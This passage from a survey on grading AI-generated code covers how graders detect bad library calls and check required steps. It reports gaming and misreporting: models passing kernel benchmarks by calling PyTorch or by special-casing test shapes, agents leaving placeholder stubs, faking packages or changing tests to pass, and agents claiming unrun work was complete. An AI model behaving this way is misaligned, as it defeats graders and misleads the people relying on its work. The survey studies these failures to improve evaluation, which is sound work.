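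The tools also flagged many programs that were fine. Among the larger models' BigCodeBench programs that Pyright flagged, only 28% to 34% contained an error. A grader that failed every flagged program for a bad call would be wrong in about two thirds of those cases.

To estimate how much better static tools could get, the researchers read 600 hallucination failures, 200 from each benchmark. They judged whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged each one for the right reason, and whether a static tool could plausibly have caught it. Two people labelled about a third of the cases, with good agreement.

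| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of a static tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column gives an estimated ceiling of 48.5% to 77%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on people's judgment of what an improved tool could do. The researchers expect detection to improve if the tool can track data and control flow and look up library definitions. The failures they attribute to the lack of these abilities make up only 72%, 49% and 40% of the three samples.

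Much of the gap between current tools and the ceiling comes from loose stubs and changing types. NumPy's `np.random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but its stub doesn't specify the number of dimensions, so the checkers accepted a list of pairs. The same operation may return a `Series` for one column of a table and a `DataFrame` for two, and a tool that doesn't track which type was returned will miss later mistakes. The grammar missed the invented argument `punctuation_pattern` in a call to `CountVectorizer` for a simpler reason. The program had imported that class by name, so the call had no library prefix to match.

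Other failures are beyond any tool that reads only the code:

| Cause | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt leaves the input or output unclear | 1.1% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| The tests accept only one of several valid solutions | 15.8% | 4.0% | 11.6% |
| The test itself has an error | 2.8% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| The failure depends on the data or on the model's logic | 8.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% |

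A BigCodeBench prompt might mention a "dataset" without specifying its type. If the model writes code for a pandas table and the test supplies a NumPy array, the program crashes with an error that looks like a bad library call. Miranda-Pena and colleagues link this vagueness to prompt length, but length can't fully explain it. BigCodeBench's prompts are about three quarters as long as DS-1000's, but its share of failures from unclear prompts is about thirty times higher.

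A test can reject a valid call, for example when it checks a plot's title. It can read the title with `ax.get_title()` or `plt.gca().get_title()`, and which one works depends on how the program set the title. The benchmarks' tests try only one, so a correct program can fail. These false rejections were included in the sample as hallucinations by the model.

Fixing bad calls reduced crashes much more than it improved correctness. When o3-mini repaired Gemma2 2B's failing DS-1000 programs, the share that ran rose from 47% to 78%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 6% to 10%. Forcing the small models to follow the grammar as they wrote code reduced hallucinations on Odex but had mixed effects on the other two benchmarks.

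The detection rates probably don't apply to current models, which make different mistakes. The obstacles should last longer, because they come from the stubs, the prompts and the tests. A type checker still gives a grader useful warnings. It takes a second or two per program and can flag a bad call on a line that no test reached.

### Calls that exist only in some versions

The study's examples of imaginary features include `tf.Session()`, a standard call in the first version of TensorFlow, and `use_line_collection`, an argument that older versions of Matplotlib accepted. Whether a call exists depends on the version of the library, so a grader has to choose a version before judging the call.

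Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) fixed the version of every library in *DS-1000* for this reason, noting that `tf.math.reciprocal(A)` works only in newer versions of TensorFlow. They used pandas 1.3.5, which still had the `DataFrame.append` method that pandas 2.0 removed, so a program that calls it can pass DS-1000's tests but crash on a current installation. Type stubs also describe a particular version, and a checker whose stubs don't match the installed library can flag valid calls and miss invalid ones.

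*LibEvoBench* (2026) records which calls exist in each version of a library. It starts from GitHub projects that pin a library to an exact version and uses static analysis against that version to find the full name of each call. It treats a call as deprecated once it is dropped from the documentation, even if the call still runs, so a program can be wrong by the documentation but right by the installed code.

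*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) handles that disagreement by reporting two scores. The lenient one accepts deprecated calls that still work, and the strict one accepts only current calls. The best of its customised models scored 26.8% on the strict measure and about five points more on the lenient one. The relevant score depends on whether the task requires code that runs today or code that follows the library's current interface.

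A library call can also change its behaviour between versions while keeping its name, and a type checker may not catch this. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) tests for such changes by running each program under an old and a new version of the library. Its benchmark excludes any task whose generated solution passes under both, since that task doesn't reveal a version problem.

Avoiding wrong library calls depends largely on the task description. GPT-5.2 gave Majdoub and colleagues outdated LangChain imports, but their prompt hadn't named a version, so the model couldn't determine which release the user had.

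### Requirements to use or avoid something

Reading the file with `csv` breaks a requirement about how to do the task but isn't a library error, so a check for it has to start from the task description.

DS-1000 was an early benchmark to check the keywords or calls in a solution as well as run tests on it. Lai and colleagues adapted its 1,000 problems from 451 questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. Of these problems, 19.4% have keyword or call checks, which are called surface-form constraints. They apply to 36.4% of the NumPy problems, 12.0% of the pandas problems and none of the Matplotlib problems.

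A program can return the right numbers and still not do what the user asked. For example, a Python loop can give the same result as a NumPy operation on a whole array, but it is much slower. The grader for one NumPy problem therefore rejects any program with a `for` or `while` in its syntax tree. In a SciPy problem, the user wants to remove the diagonal from a sparse matrix (one that stores only its non-zero entries) without converting it to an ordinary matrix and back, so the grader rejects `.toarray()`, `.todense()` and two other ways to convert it.

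The researchers reviewed 2,800 programs by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, to measure how often the grader was wrong. Of the programs it accepted, 1.8% were wrong, and of those it rejected, 0.5% were correct. At least one wrong program passed on 5.7% of the sampled problems. These are good figures for a benchmark with an average of 1.6 tests per problem. However, they measure the tests and the constraints together, so they don't show how much the constraints contributed, and a stronger model might get around the constraints in ways Codex never tried.

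*DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, covers ten libraries and runs 200 tests per problem by default. Running that many tests makes wrong results much harder to miss, but it doesn't replace a constraint on how the code is written, because tests that compare results can't distinguish a loop from an array operation that returns the same numbers.

A list of forbidden calls misses any that its author didn't think of. For example, multiplying a sparse matrix by an ordinary identity matrix also produces an ordinary matrix, but uses none of the four conversions on the SciPy list. A checker can instead list what the program may use and reject everything else. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) does this for code that runs on Meta's AI chips. Its checker permits more than 200 operations from one library and only a few from PyTorch, mostly for creating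 and reshaping arrays. It also bans the built-in functions that run code from a string, which could hide a call from the checker. A list of permitted calls lets fewer unwanted calls through, but it also rejects any harmless call that its author forgot to include.

Checks for required calls need similar care. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a set of 328 problems tied to particular library versions, reports how many solutions call every library function that the reference solution calls. This is only a secondary measure, because a correct program may use other functions.

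Writing these checks by hand takes time, so some researchers have models do it. *ContextCov* (2026) takes the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and turns instructions such as "NEVER use npm run compile" into executable checks. It turns rules about a project's architecture into guidelines for a reviewer instead. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) has a model invent only requirements that can be checked from the code's syntax tree. This makes grading easy but excludes every requirement that involves speed or meaning.

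### Four ways to look for a call

Suppose a grader wants to confirm that `summarise` reads its file with `pd.read_csv`.

**Text search** looks for the characters `pd.read_csv` in the source. It accepts a program that mentions the call only in a comment, and it rejects one that imports the function with `from pandas import read_csv as load` and then calls `load(path)`.

**Syntax-tree search** parses the program first, so it ignores comments. If it also follows the imports, it can resolve an alias such as `load` to pandas' `read_csv`. It can't resolve a name that the program builds at runtime, as in `getattr(pd, "read_" + kind)`. A simple version also accepts a call inside a function that the program never uses.

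**Call tracing** runs the program and records which functions it calls. It detects a call even if the program uses an alias for the function or calls it through a wrapper, a function whose only job is to call another one. But the trace also includes calls that a library makes internally. With the option `engine="python"`, `pd.read_csv` uses the `csv` module, so a rule against any call to `csv` would fail a program that follows the instructions. The grader can avoid this by counting only calls that come directly from the model's code. Tracing also misses calls that the test inputs don't trigger.

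**A test double** is a stand-in that replaces a real function during a test. (Programmers call some of these "stubs" as well, but they have nothing to do with type stubs.) The double can record each call, and it can also return data of the tester's choosing. In this test, the file on disk gives Ana's amount as 30 and the double returns a table that gives it as 99:

```python
import pandas as pd
from unittest.mock import patch

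fake = pd.DataFrame({"order_id": [1], "email": ["ana"], "amount": [99]})

with patch("pandas.read_csv", return_value=fake) as reader:
    result = summarise("orders.csv")

reader.assert_called()
assert list(dict(result).values()) == [99]
```

A program that calls `pd.read_csv`, discards the table and reads the file again with `csv` would pass a check that traces calls, but here it returns 30 and fails.

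The double can also make the test fail correct programs. If the model's file says `from pandas import read_csv` and Python loads it before the test installs the double, the program keeps the real function and fails the test. A program that uses `pd.read_table(path, sep=",")`, which reads the same file with pandas just as well, also fails unless the tester thought to add a double for that function too.

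| Case | Text search | Syntax-tree search | Call tracing | Test double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported under another name | Can miss it | Finds it if it follows imports | Finds it | Finds it if installed first |
| Wrapper in another file | Misses it | Misses it unless it reads that file | Finds it | Finds it |
| Named only in a comment | Wrongly accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Inside a function that never runs | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts unless it follows calls | Rejects | Rejects |
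| Called, but the result is unused | Wrongly accepts | Usually accepts | Wrongly accepts | Rejects if the fake data differ |

A careful grader would both run the program and search its code statically. Running the program is usually the better way to check for a required call, since a static search can't establish that the call happens. A static search helps with forbidden calls because it covers branches that no test reaches.

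### "Use recursion"

Programming courses have long had this problem. An autograder, a program that marks students' work, may need to enforce a rule such as "use recursion", meaning that the function must call itself. A simple syntax-tree check looks for a call to the function's own name and for the absence of `for` and `while`. This solution passes it:

```python
import math

def factorial(n):
    if False:
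        return factorial(n - 1)
    return math.prod(range(1, n + 1))
```

The recursive call never runs, and `math.prod` does the multiplication. The same check wrongly rejects genuine recursion in which `is_even` calls `is_odd` and `is_odd` calls `is_even`, because neither function contains its own name. An autograder can handle that case by listing which functions call which and looking for a cycle.

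A dynamic check catches the fake solution above. The grader replaces `factorial` with a wrapper that counts each call and passes it on to the original. For an input of 5, a recursive solution calls the function several times, while the fake calls it once. The wrapper would miss recursion inside a helper function, but a call tracer would find it.

### Does it matter how the program got the result?

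One could object that the choice of library shouldn't affect the grade. A company that gets the right totals has little reason to care which module read the file, and every check on how the code gets its result adds a way to fail good code.

The objection is a good one when the task requires a particular method in place of a result that nobody measured. A ban on loops is usually about speed, and a ban on converting a sparse matrix is usually about memory. A grader can time the program on a large array or record its peak memory use. It then needs no list of forbidden calls and can accept a solution that the list's author didn't anticipate.

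Some programs that seem to cheat on the method can also be failed simply for giving wrong results. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to write a fast GPU program for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, and GPT-5.5's program returned them unchanged whenever they had the shape used in the tests. It passed with a reported 374-times speedup. Hidden tests that included negative numbers caught it without any rule about how to compute ReLU.

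But sometimes the result is already available, and what matters is how the code produces it. A teacher who sets the factorial exercise already has the factorials. The same is true of benchmarks for GPU *kernels*, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. A typical task provides a working PyTorch program and asks for the same computation in Triton, a language for writing kernels. A model can return correct output by calling PyTorch again, and better tests of the output can't detect this, because the output is right on every input.

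Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TritonRL*, measured how much this matters. They graded models' kernels once on output alone and once with added checks on means. The checks looked for a Triton kernel, confirmed that the program called it, flagged any reliance on PyTorch's ready-made operations, and asked a language model whether the kernel did the required work. The figures below are the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, on tasks that chain several operations together:

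| Model | Output only | With checks on means |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 | 65% | 14% |
| TritonRL (best version) | 37% | 28% |

On output alone, AutoTriton ranks first in the table and TritonRL last, but adding the checks reverses their positions. The effect was smaller on tasks with a single operation, where AutoTriton fell from 87% to 57% and GPT-OSS from 87% to 81%. TritonRL was trained with rewards for passing these same checks, which partly explains its lead. If the language model wrongly rejected any code, the measured drops are also too large.

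AutoTriton's training included a weak check that the code used Triton. According to *Dr. Kernel* (2026), the training gave no reward to code without `@triton.jit`, the line that marks a function as a Triton kernel. The model still wrote marked kernels that its code never called.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, closed that gap with a reachability check. It starts from the class the test calls, collects every name the class mentions, looks inside each function or class with one of those names, and repeats until no new names appear. If no kernel is among them, the program gets a reward of zero. The check rejects a kernel that nothing calls but accepts one in a branch that never runs, because its name still appears there. The researchers therefore added a language model to read the programs that passed.

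The order of the checks can also matter. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the static check first and doesn't run programs that bypass the Triton kernel, so the model can't earn partial credit for correct output that PyTorch produced.

These checks still depend on what the task allows. Many of the programs that failed Woo and colleagues' checks did part of the work in Triton and left the rest to PyTorch. If the task says to write the whole computation in Triton, these programs violate it. If it only asks for a faster program that uses a Triton kernel, some of them may comply, and the grader would be wrong to reject those.

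## What it takes to show that a required step was performed

A program can call the right function and then throw the result away. Suppose a model remembers that `summarise` must remove repeated orders, and writes this:

```python
df = pd.read_csv(path)
df.drop_duplicates(subset="order_id")
```

In pandas, `drop_duplicates` returns a new table and leaves the original unchanged. This program never stores the new table, so Python discards it, and the totals still count repeated orders twice. Whether a grader decides that the program "performed" the removal depends on how it interprets that word.

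### Four readings

The phrase "the code performs step S" has at least four readings, each stronger than the one before:

- *Presence*: the program contains code for the step.
- *Execution*: that code runs.
- *Effect*: the code changes the output, or something else that the specification asks for, such as a stored file.
- *Intended effect*: the change is the one that the specification meant.

| Code | Presence | Execution | Effect | Intended effect |
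|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct line, inside `if False:` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `df.drop_duplicates(subset="order_id")` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `df = df.drop_duplicates()` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `df = df.drop_duplicates(subset="order_id")` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The call without a column name removes only fully identical rows, so it has an effect, but not the intended one.

A step has an effect if deleting its code and passing the data on unchanged would change the program's output, or another required result, for at least one valid input. Mutation testing makes the same deletion to check whether any test then fails. The deletion has to cover all the code for the step at once. If a program removes duplicates twice in a row, deleting either line alone changes nothing, even though the program does remove them.

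Users normally want a required step to have its intended effect. Graders often check only that the code for the step is present or that it ran, because those are much easier to verify. The rest of the difficulty comes from the gap between these checks and what the user wanted.

### Cases that a simple check gets wrong

In the examples below, `hash_email` is a helper function that returns the SHA-256 hash of one address.

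**The steps come in another order.** The task description mentions the hashing before the totals, but a program can add up the amounts first and hash the addresses afterwards:

```python
df = df.drop_duplicates(subset="order_id")
totals = df.groupby("email")["amount"].sum()
totals.index = totals.index.map(hash_email)
return totals.sort_values(ascending=False)
```

If the description says to hash the email addresses and then group by them, a program that groups first still returns the same totals under the same hashes, because two different addresses practically never have the same SHA-256 hash. Two customers with equal totals may come out in a different order, and a row with no email is left out without a warning, whereas hashing first would crash on it. The description doesn't cover either case, so the program should pass. It would fail only if the description gave a reason for the order,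 for example that other code logs the table halfway through and must not log real addresses.

**A library call does the step internally.** The expression `df.groupby("order_id").first()` reduces each order to one row without mentioning duplicates, so a grader who searches for `drop_duplicates` would wrongly conclude that the step is missing. But `first()` takes the first non-missing value in each column. If order 1 appears with a blank amount and then with 35, the result contains the 35 from the second row. The program therefore works as intended only on files without blanks. Using `head(1)` instead keeps the first row unchanged.

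The line `df.groupby(df["email"].map(hash_email))["amount"].sum()` hashes the email addresses and groups the rows by hash in one expression. The returned totals are labeled with hashes, but the table's `email` column doesn't change. A checker that inspects the column afterward will find real addresses and may wrongly conclude that the hashing step was skipped.

**The step makes no difference on any valid file.** Suppose the company guaranteed that its export never repeats an order, but still asked for only the first row for each order. No valid file would then distinguish a program that removes duplicates from one that doesn't, so by the definition above the step has no effect, even in a program that follows the text exactly. The grader has to decide why the company included the instruction. If it was a safeguard against a faulty export, a file with repeated orders is a fair test despite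 the guarantee. If it was left over from an older version of the task, failing a program for skipping the step achieves nothing.

**A placeholder stands in for the step.** A model may write a function with the right name and leave the work for later:

```python
def remove_duplicate_orders(df):
    # In a real implementation, repeated orders would be removed here.
    return df
```

If the program contains `df = remove_duplicate_orders(df)`, the function runs and its result passes unchanged to the output. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) asked a small model for a C++ function that validates a website's HTML. The model's reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries to use, but the function contained only comments and `return true`. It would pass any test that used only valid pages.

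A program can perform every required step and still be wrong, because an extra step can spoil the result. In an example from Tambon and colleagues, the early model Codex was asked for code that returns a program's command-line flags. Its code collected the flags and then sorted them, which the task didn't require, so the output was wrong.

### Steps that leave no trace in the return value

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) gives an example in which the missing step affects security. The task is to write a web endpoint that registers new users. The endpoint must check the email address and password length, and store the password only as a hash made with bcrypt, a deliberately slow function designed for passwords. The model's program runs, but it stores the password exactly as the user typed it. *CIFE* marks two of the four requirements as met: the program uses the requested web libraries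 and passes values to the database safely. It marks the requirements to validate the input and hash the password as violated.

This program also leaves the new user's number out of its response, so a test of the response would fail it for a reason unrelated to password hashing. If the number were included, the response to a valid request would look the same whether or not the program hashed the password.

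To check the hashing, a tester has to look at its side effect, the stored value. The test can register a user with a known password, read the stored value from the database, and use the bcrypt library to check whether the two match. This fails any program that stores the plain password, even one that also computes a bcrypt hash and would pass a check for the call. But a test that reads only the database won't catch a program that stores the right hash and also writes the password to a log file, which breaks the task's "never in plaintext" requirement.

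Other steps need other evidence:

| Step | What a test can observe | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Set a random seed before drawing numbers | Two fresh runs give the same result | So does a program that draws no random numbers |
| Close a file | A test double records the call to `close()` | Python often closes a forgotten file by itself, so the omission may do no harm |
| Reject invalid input | An invalid file causes an error | The program may have crashed for another reason |

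The mistake in the last row is easy to make. If the task said to raise an error when the `amount` column is missing, `summarise` would appear to comply even if it did no validation, because pandas raises a `KeyError` when the program asks for a missing column. The test has to check which error occurred and, if the specification requires it, that the program stopped before doing anything else.

### Traces

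A trace is direct evidence that a step ran, at least for the inputs tested. Checking only that the code is present is a poor substitute. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a comparison by the developers of SetupX, an agent that prepares repositories so that their tests can run. On one benchmark, 90% of the prepared repositories passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the dependencies were imported.

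A trace that records only calls looks the same whether or not the program assigns the result of `drop_duplicates`. Recording values as well helps. If one of three orders is a repeat and the table still has three rows when the program groups it, the removal had no effect. But the tester has to know which variable to watch, and this can go wrong, as with the expression that hashes and groups at once.

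### Following the data

Data-flow analysis works out which values each statement reads and writes, usually without running the program. *Program slicing* uses this information to find every statement that may affect a chosen value at a chosen point. For `summarise`, the natural choice is the returned value:

```python
df = pd.read_csv(path)                           # 1
df.drop_duplicates(subset="order_id")            # 2
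df["email"] = df["email"].apply(hash_email)      # 3
totals = df.groupby("email")["amount"].sum()     # 4
return totals.sort_values(ascending=False)       # 5
```

The tool works backwards from line 5, which uses `totals` from line 4. Line 4 uses `df`, including the `email` column that line 3 replaced, and line 3 uses the table from line 1. Nothing uses the result of line 2, so line 2 isn't in the slice, and the tool has found the fault without a test file.

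Traditional slicers do this with a dependence graph, as *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains. The graph has an edge wherever one statement depends on another, and the slice is everything the tool can reach from the chosen point.

The tool needs a description of how the pandas method behaves to leave line 2 out. With the option `inplace=True`, the same method changes `df` itself, so the line would be correct without an assignment. A slicer with no description of the library has to treat every method call as a possible change to the object, so it keeps line 2. This leads to a false acceptance in grading, because the useless call appears to contribute to the output.

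*SLICEMATE* (2025) says that a slice can be wrong by missing relevant code or including irrelevant code. Missing code also matters to a grader because it makes a real step look as if it had no effect, so a compliant program fails. According to the 2026 slicing paper, language models make both errors when they produce slices, and sometimes add code that isn't in the original program.

Even a perfect slice shows only that a statement *may* affect the output. The placeholder `remove_duplicate_orders` stays in the slice because the table passes through it, and `drop_duplicates()` without a column name stays for the same reason. A slice can expose a discarded result, but it can't show that the program did the right thing with a result it kept.

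### Rules on the order of calls

Some steps work only as a sequence. Python's `hashlib` lets a program create a SHA-256 object, feed it data with `update`, and then ask for the hash:

```python
def hash_email(e):
    h = hashlib.sha256()
    return h.hexdigest()
```

This version never calls `update`, so it returns the hash of an empty text for every customer. `summarise` would then merge all the customers into one. The result is wrong even though the hashing code is present, runs and changes the output.

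A rule can describe the permitted sequences. Krüger, Späth and colleagues (2018), in *CrySL*, designed a language for such rules and wrote 23 of them for Java's standard cryptography library. The rule for Java's hashing class, slightly simplified, is a regular expression over calls:

`create, (digest with data | update+, digest)`

The bar means "or" and the plus sign means "one or more". After creating the object, a program must either pass the data in the final call or call `update` at least once before that call. The tool turns the rule into a state machine, follows each object through the program, and warns if the calls could come in a forbidden order or stop too early.

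Another rule requires a step that can't be checked from a return value. A Java `PBEKeySpec` object holds a password while the program derives an encryption key from it, and the program should call `clearPassword` afterward. The tool reported 157 of these objects for breaking the rule. Krüger and colleagues inspected three, and in all three the program never cleared the password.

The tool checked 10,000 Android apps, of which 4,349 used the library in their own code. About 95% of those broke at least one rule, and two thirds (2,896 apps) broke a rule on the order of calls. The figures show that code can be in everyday use with a required call missing, but they don't predict how often a model would make the same mistakes, because people wrote these apps years before coding agents existed.

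In 50 apps that two of the researchers checked by hand, the tool gave 27 warnings about call order, of which 25 were right, and missed four violations. The two false alarms occurred because the tool treats both sides of every `if` as possible, even where one side can never run. It missed the four violations because a supporting analysis ran out of time.

These figures measure whether the tool applied its rules correctly, not whether the rules were right for each app. A rule also covers only what its author put in it, so a program that passes the wrong text to `update` still satisfies the rule for hashing. A rule written for one task can also be too strict. A grader that required "hash the emails, then group" would reject a program that groups first and returns the same totals.

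### What Rice's theorem rules out

Every method so far misses something, and one might hope that a cleverer tool would not. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 limits that hope. Applied to the duplicate orders, the argument goes like this:

1. "The returned totals count each order once" is a property of behaviour alone. If two programs return the same result for every input, either both have it or neither does.
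2. The property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and some don't.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour correctly for all programs.
4. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its totals count each order once.

The proof of the third premise is short enough to sketch. Suppose someone had a checker that was always right. Pick any other program, and build this one:

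```python
def summarise(path):
    other_program()
    return correct_summarise(path)
```

The function returns the right totals if `other_program` finishes and returns nothing if `other_program` runs forever. We could therefore use the checker's verdict to tell whether `other_program` finishes, whatever program it is. Deciding this for all programs is the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve.

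The first premise excludes whether a line is present, because that is a property of the text. An algorithm can decide whether a given line appears in a file. Whether a line runs doesn't fit the premise exactly either, because two programs with the same behaviour can contain different lines. The same construction still covers whether a line runs, since the last line of the function runs only if `other_program` finishes.

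The conclusion concerns a single checker for *all* programs. It leaves open whether someone can reach a sound verdict on one program, and for a short program that is often easy. Here is a proof that the correct `summarise` counts each order once, assuming that every row has an email and an order number:

1. `drop_duplicates(subset="order_id")` leaves one row for each order.
2. Hashing changes the `email` column and neither adds nor removes rows.
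3. Grouping and summing adds each row's amount to exactly one total.
4. Sorting changes only the order of the totals.

The proof relies on pandas behaving as documented, but it covers every valid file, which no finite set of tests can do. Showing that a program is wrong can be even simpler, because one file on which it returns a wrong total is enough.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out an automatic checker that answers "don't know" for some programs, accepts only programs written in a restricted style, or makes errors in only one direction. The CrySL tool tends to warn when its analysis is inconclusive, which is one source of its false alarms. Checking large programs is still hard, but Rice's theorem doesn't explain why a grader would miss the absence of `drop_duplicates` in a ten-line function.

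### When the text doesn't settle the question

Even a perfect checker needs a precise definition of the step it is checking. "Keep only the first row" could mean the first row in the file or the row for the order with the earliest date. This ambiguity is in the task description, so analyzing the code cannot resolve it.

Coding agents sometimes face this problem while they work and settle it in their own favour. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies cases in which an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one task, a method had to repair the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", the ones that had already converted correctly. DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. It then chose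 to merge everything, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. The agent called the phrase ambiguous, but the reading used in the tests is more natural, since a field with a new value has hardly been preserved.

Wang and Zhang asked agents to report such choices before writing any code, and sorted the reasons into four types. The examples in the table apply their types to `summarise`:

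| Reason | Example | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | "First row" means any one row | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases will not arise | The file won't repeat an order | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | Removing fully identical rows will do | 19 | 32 |
| Two requirements conflict | Dropping rows would change the total amount | 13 | 23 |

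GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek did so in 105. These figures come from the agents' own reports, include choices the agent had not finally made, and rely on labels from two other models, so they are not counts of violations. A researcher checked only the cases where those two models disagreed.

The wording of the question mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna's average pass rate rose from 44.3% to 50.2% when one message asked the agent to advise the task's maintainers on the description and a second asked it to reconsider each choice it had reported. In a single run without the advisory role, the rate was 43.4%. An agent that has accepted its own interpretation apparently has little to report when asked about it directly.

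### How often models leave placeholders

Mahmud and colleagues checked 5,145 C++ functions for placeholders. Four small open models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, wrote the functions from sections of real requirements documents. A script classed a function as a *stub* if it was empty, did something trivial such as returning a constant, or contained wording such as "in a real implementation". The script classed 27.8% of the functions written with an ordinary prompt as stubs, and 28.5% of those written with a prompt that asked for secure code. Most of the stubs were empty.

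The script overcounted stubs, partly because a constant can be the right return value. On a sample checked by hand, one annotator agreed with 65% of its stub labels and the other with 82%. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a narrower definition to avoid counting correct constants. It counts an empty body or a "not implemented" error as incomplete, but counts a constant return value only if a placeholder comment or similar wording comes with it. That rule would miss a validator that always returned `true` without such wording. The two definitions err in opposite directions, so rates based on them aren't comparable.

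Mahmud and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning with their code, leaving out functions with no real statements. Among functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, the script found no check in half of those written under the secure prompt and two thirds of those written under the ordinary prompt. The script looked for any check, such as a test for an empty value, so a match doesn't show that the function contains the check its reasoning described. The researchers didn't validate this measure by hand.

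Frontier models are far larger, so these rates are weak evidence about them. Their omissions may also take other forms. *ProjDevBench* (2026), which has agents build whole projects, found through code review that some agents left out required files, used forbidden headers, or never submitted their work through version control. Running the finished program doesn't reveal faults like these.

### When the step is impossible

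Agents leave out or invent more when they can't do what the task requires. Matter built small repositories that depend on a package the agent has no legitimate way to obtain, such as one on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or changed the tests. When no rule prohibited this, Qwen3.5 Plus running in SetupX got the tests to pass in all 16 runs. A rule in the prompt forbidding replacements and requiring the agent to report the problem reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. The same rule in the repository's documentation made little difference (21 of 24), partly because many agents never opened the file.

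SetupX and Repo2Run, the other system tested, recorded most such runs as successes. Repo2Run checks only that Python can load the tests, and a fake package is enough for that.

A direct rule combined with a clear way to stop and report the problem worked best. Matter tested this combination in a simple agent built for the purpose and found no cheating in 16 runs with Qwen3.5 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. The exact rates are uncertain because this is a student report with few runs per condition, but it is plausible that having a way to stop and report the problem makes a difference.

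*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) found large differences between models in a similar experiment. The researchers withheld every fact that a task needed and recorded whether the agent said it couldn't continue. In Claude Code, Opus did so in all 8 trials, Fable in 6, Sonnet in 2 and Haiku in 1. GPT-5 in Codex did so in none of 8 trials, and GLM-5.2 in none of 6. When agents carried on, they guessed values or left placeholders, and one created all eight missing files.

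Shortcuts seem much less common when an honest solution exists. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small repositories that each contained a proper solution and a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

### Steps in the agent's own work

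Some specifications also require the agent to take certain steps as it works, such as running the tests before it finishes. The finished code usually doesn't show whether the agent took these steps, so a grader needs the log of the agent's actions.

*VISTA* (2026) checked such logs for agents that build web applications from screenshots and descriptions. The instructions told the agents to look at the screenshot before writing each page and to compare the page with the design afterwards. In 44.5% of the logs the agent never opened a screenshot, and in 73.0% it never made the page-by-page comparison. Codex skipped the screenshots in 71.1% of its runs, although it can read images. Even when a log shows that an agent opened the screenshot, that doesn't prove the agent used what it saw.

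An agent's final report is weaker evidence than its log. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' reports with the record of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and in all nine the builder claimed that the work was complete. Six of the nine came from tasks to build a new agent, and in four of those six the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports in which the builder admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

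## Language models as judges of a list of requirements

A language model can judge any program against any specification without new checking code, whereas a test that inspects a password database works for only one task and a rule about hashing calls works for only one library. Researchers call a model in this role an *LLM judge*. They usually split the specification into a list of yes-or-no items, known as a checklist or *rubric*, and ask the model about each one.

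The five requirements for `summarise` convert directly:

1. Does the program read the file with pandas?
2. Does it keep only the first row for each `order_id`?
3. Does it replace each email with its SHA-256 hash?
4. Does it return the total amount per email?
5. Does it put the largest total first?

Each item should cover one requirement, since "Does it hash the emails and sort the totals?" has no clear answer for a program that does only one. The judge also needs enough evidence to answer. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) dropped about 6% of the human-written items they collected as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including some that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date.

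The wording of an item also determines what counts as performing a step. A judge reading the original faulty `summarise` might answer yes to every item except the second, because the function contains code for the other four. The program would score 80%, although it crashes on any file that contains an order.

### From answers to a score

CIFE, the source of the earlier password example, shows how the choice of score changes the result. Gunnu and colleagues took 1,000 Python tasks from four existing collections and added an average of seven constraints to each, in 13 categories such as error handling and security. They included all the constraints in the task descriptions given to the 14 models they tested. GPT-4o-mini then judged each program against every constraint, giving a reason followed by "true" or "false".

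Suppose task *i* has *k*ᵢ constraints and the judge marks *m*ᵢ of them as met. Over *N* tasks, CIFE computes three scores:

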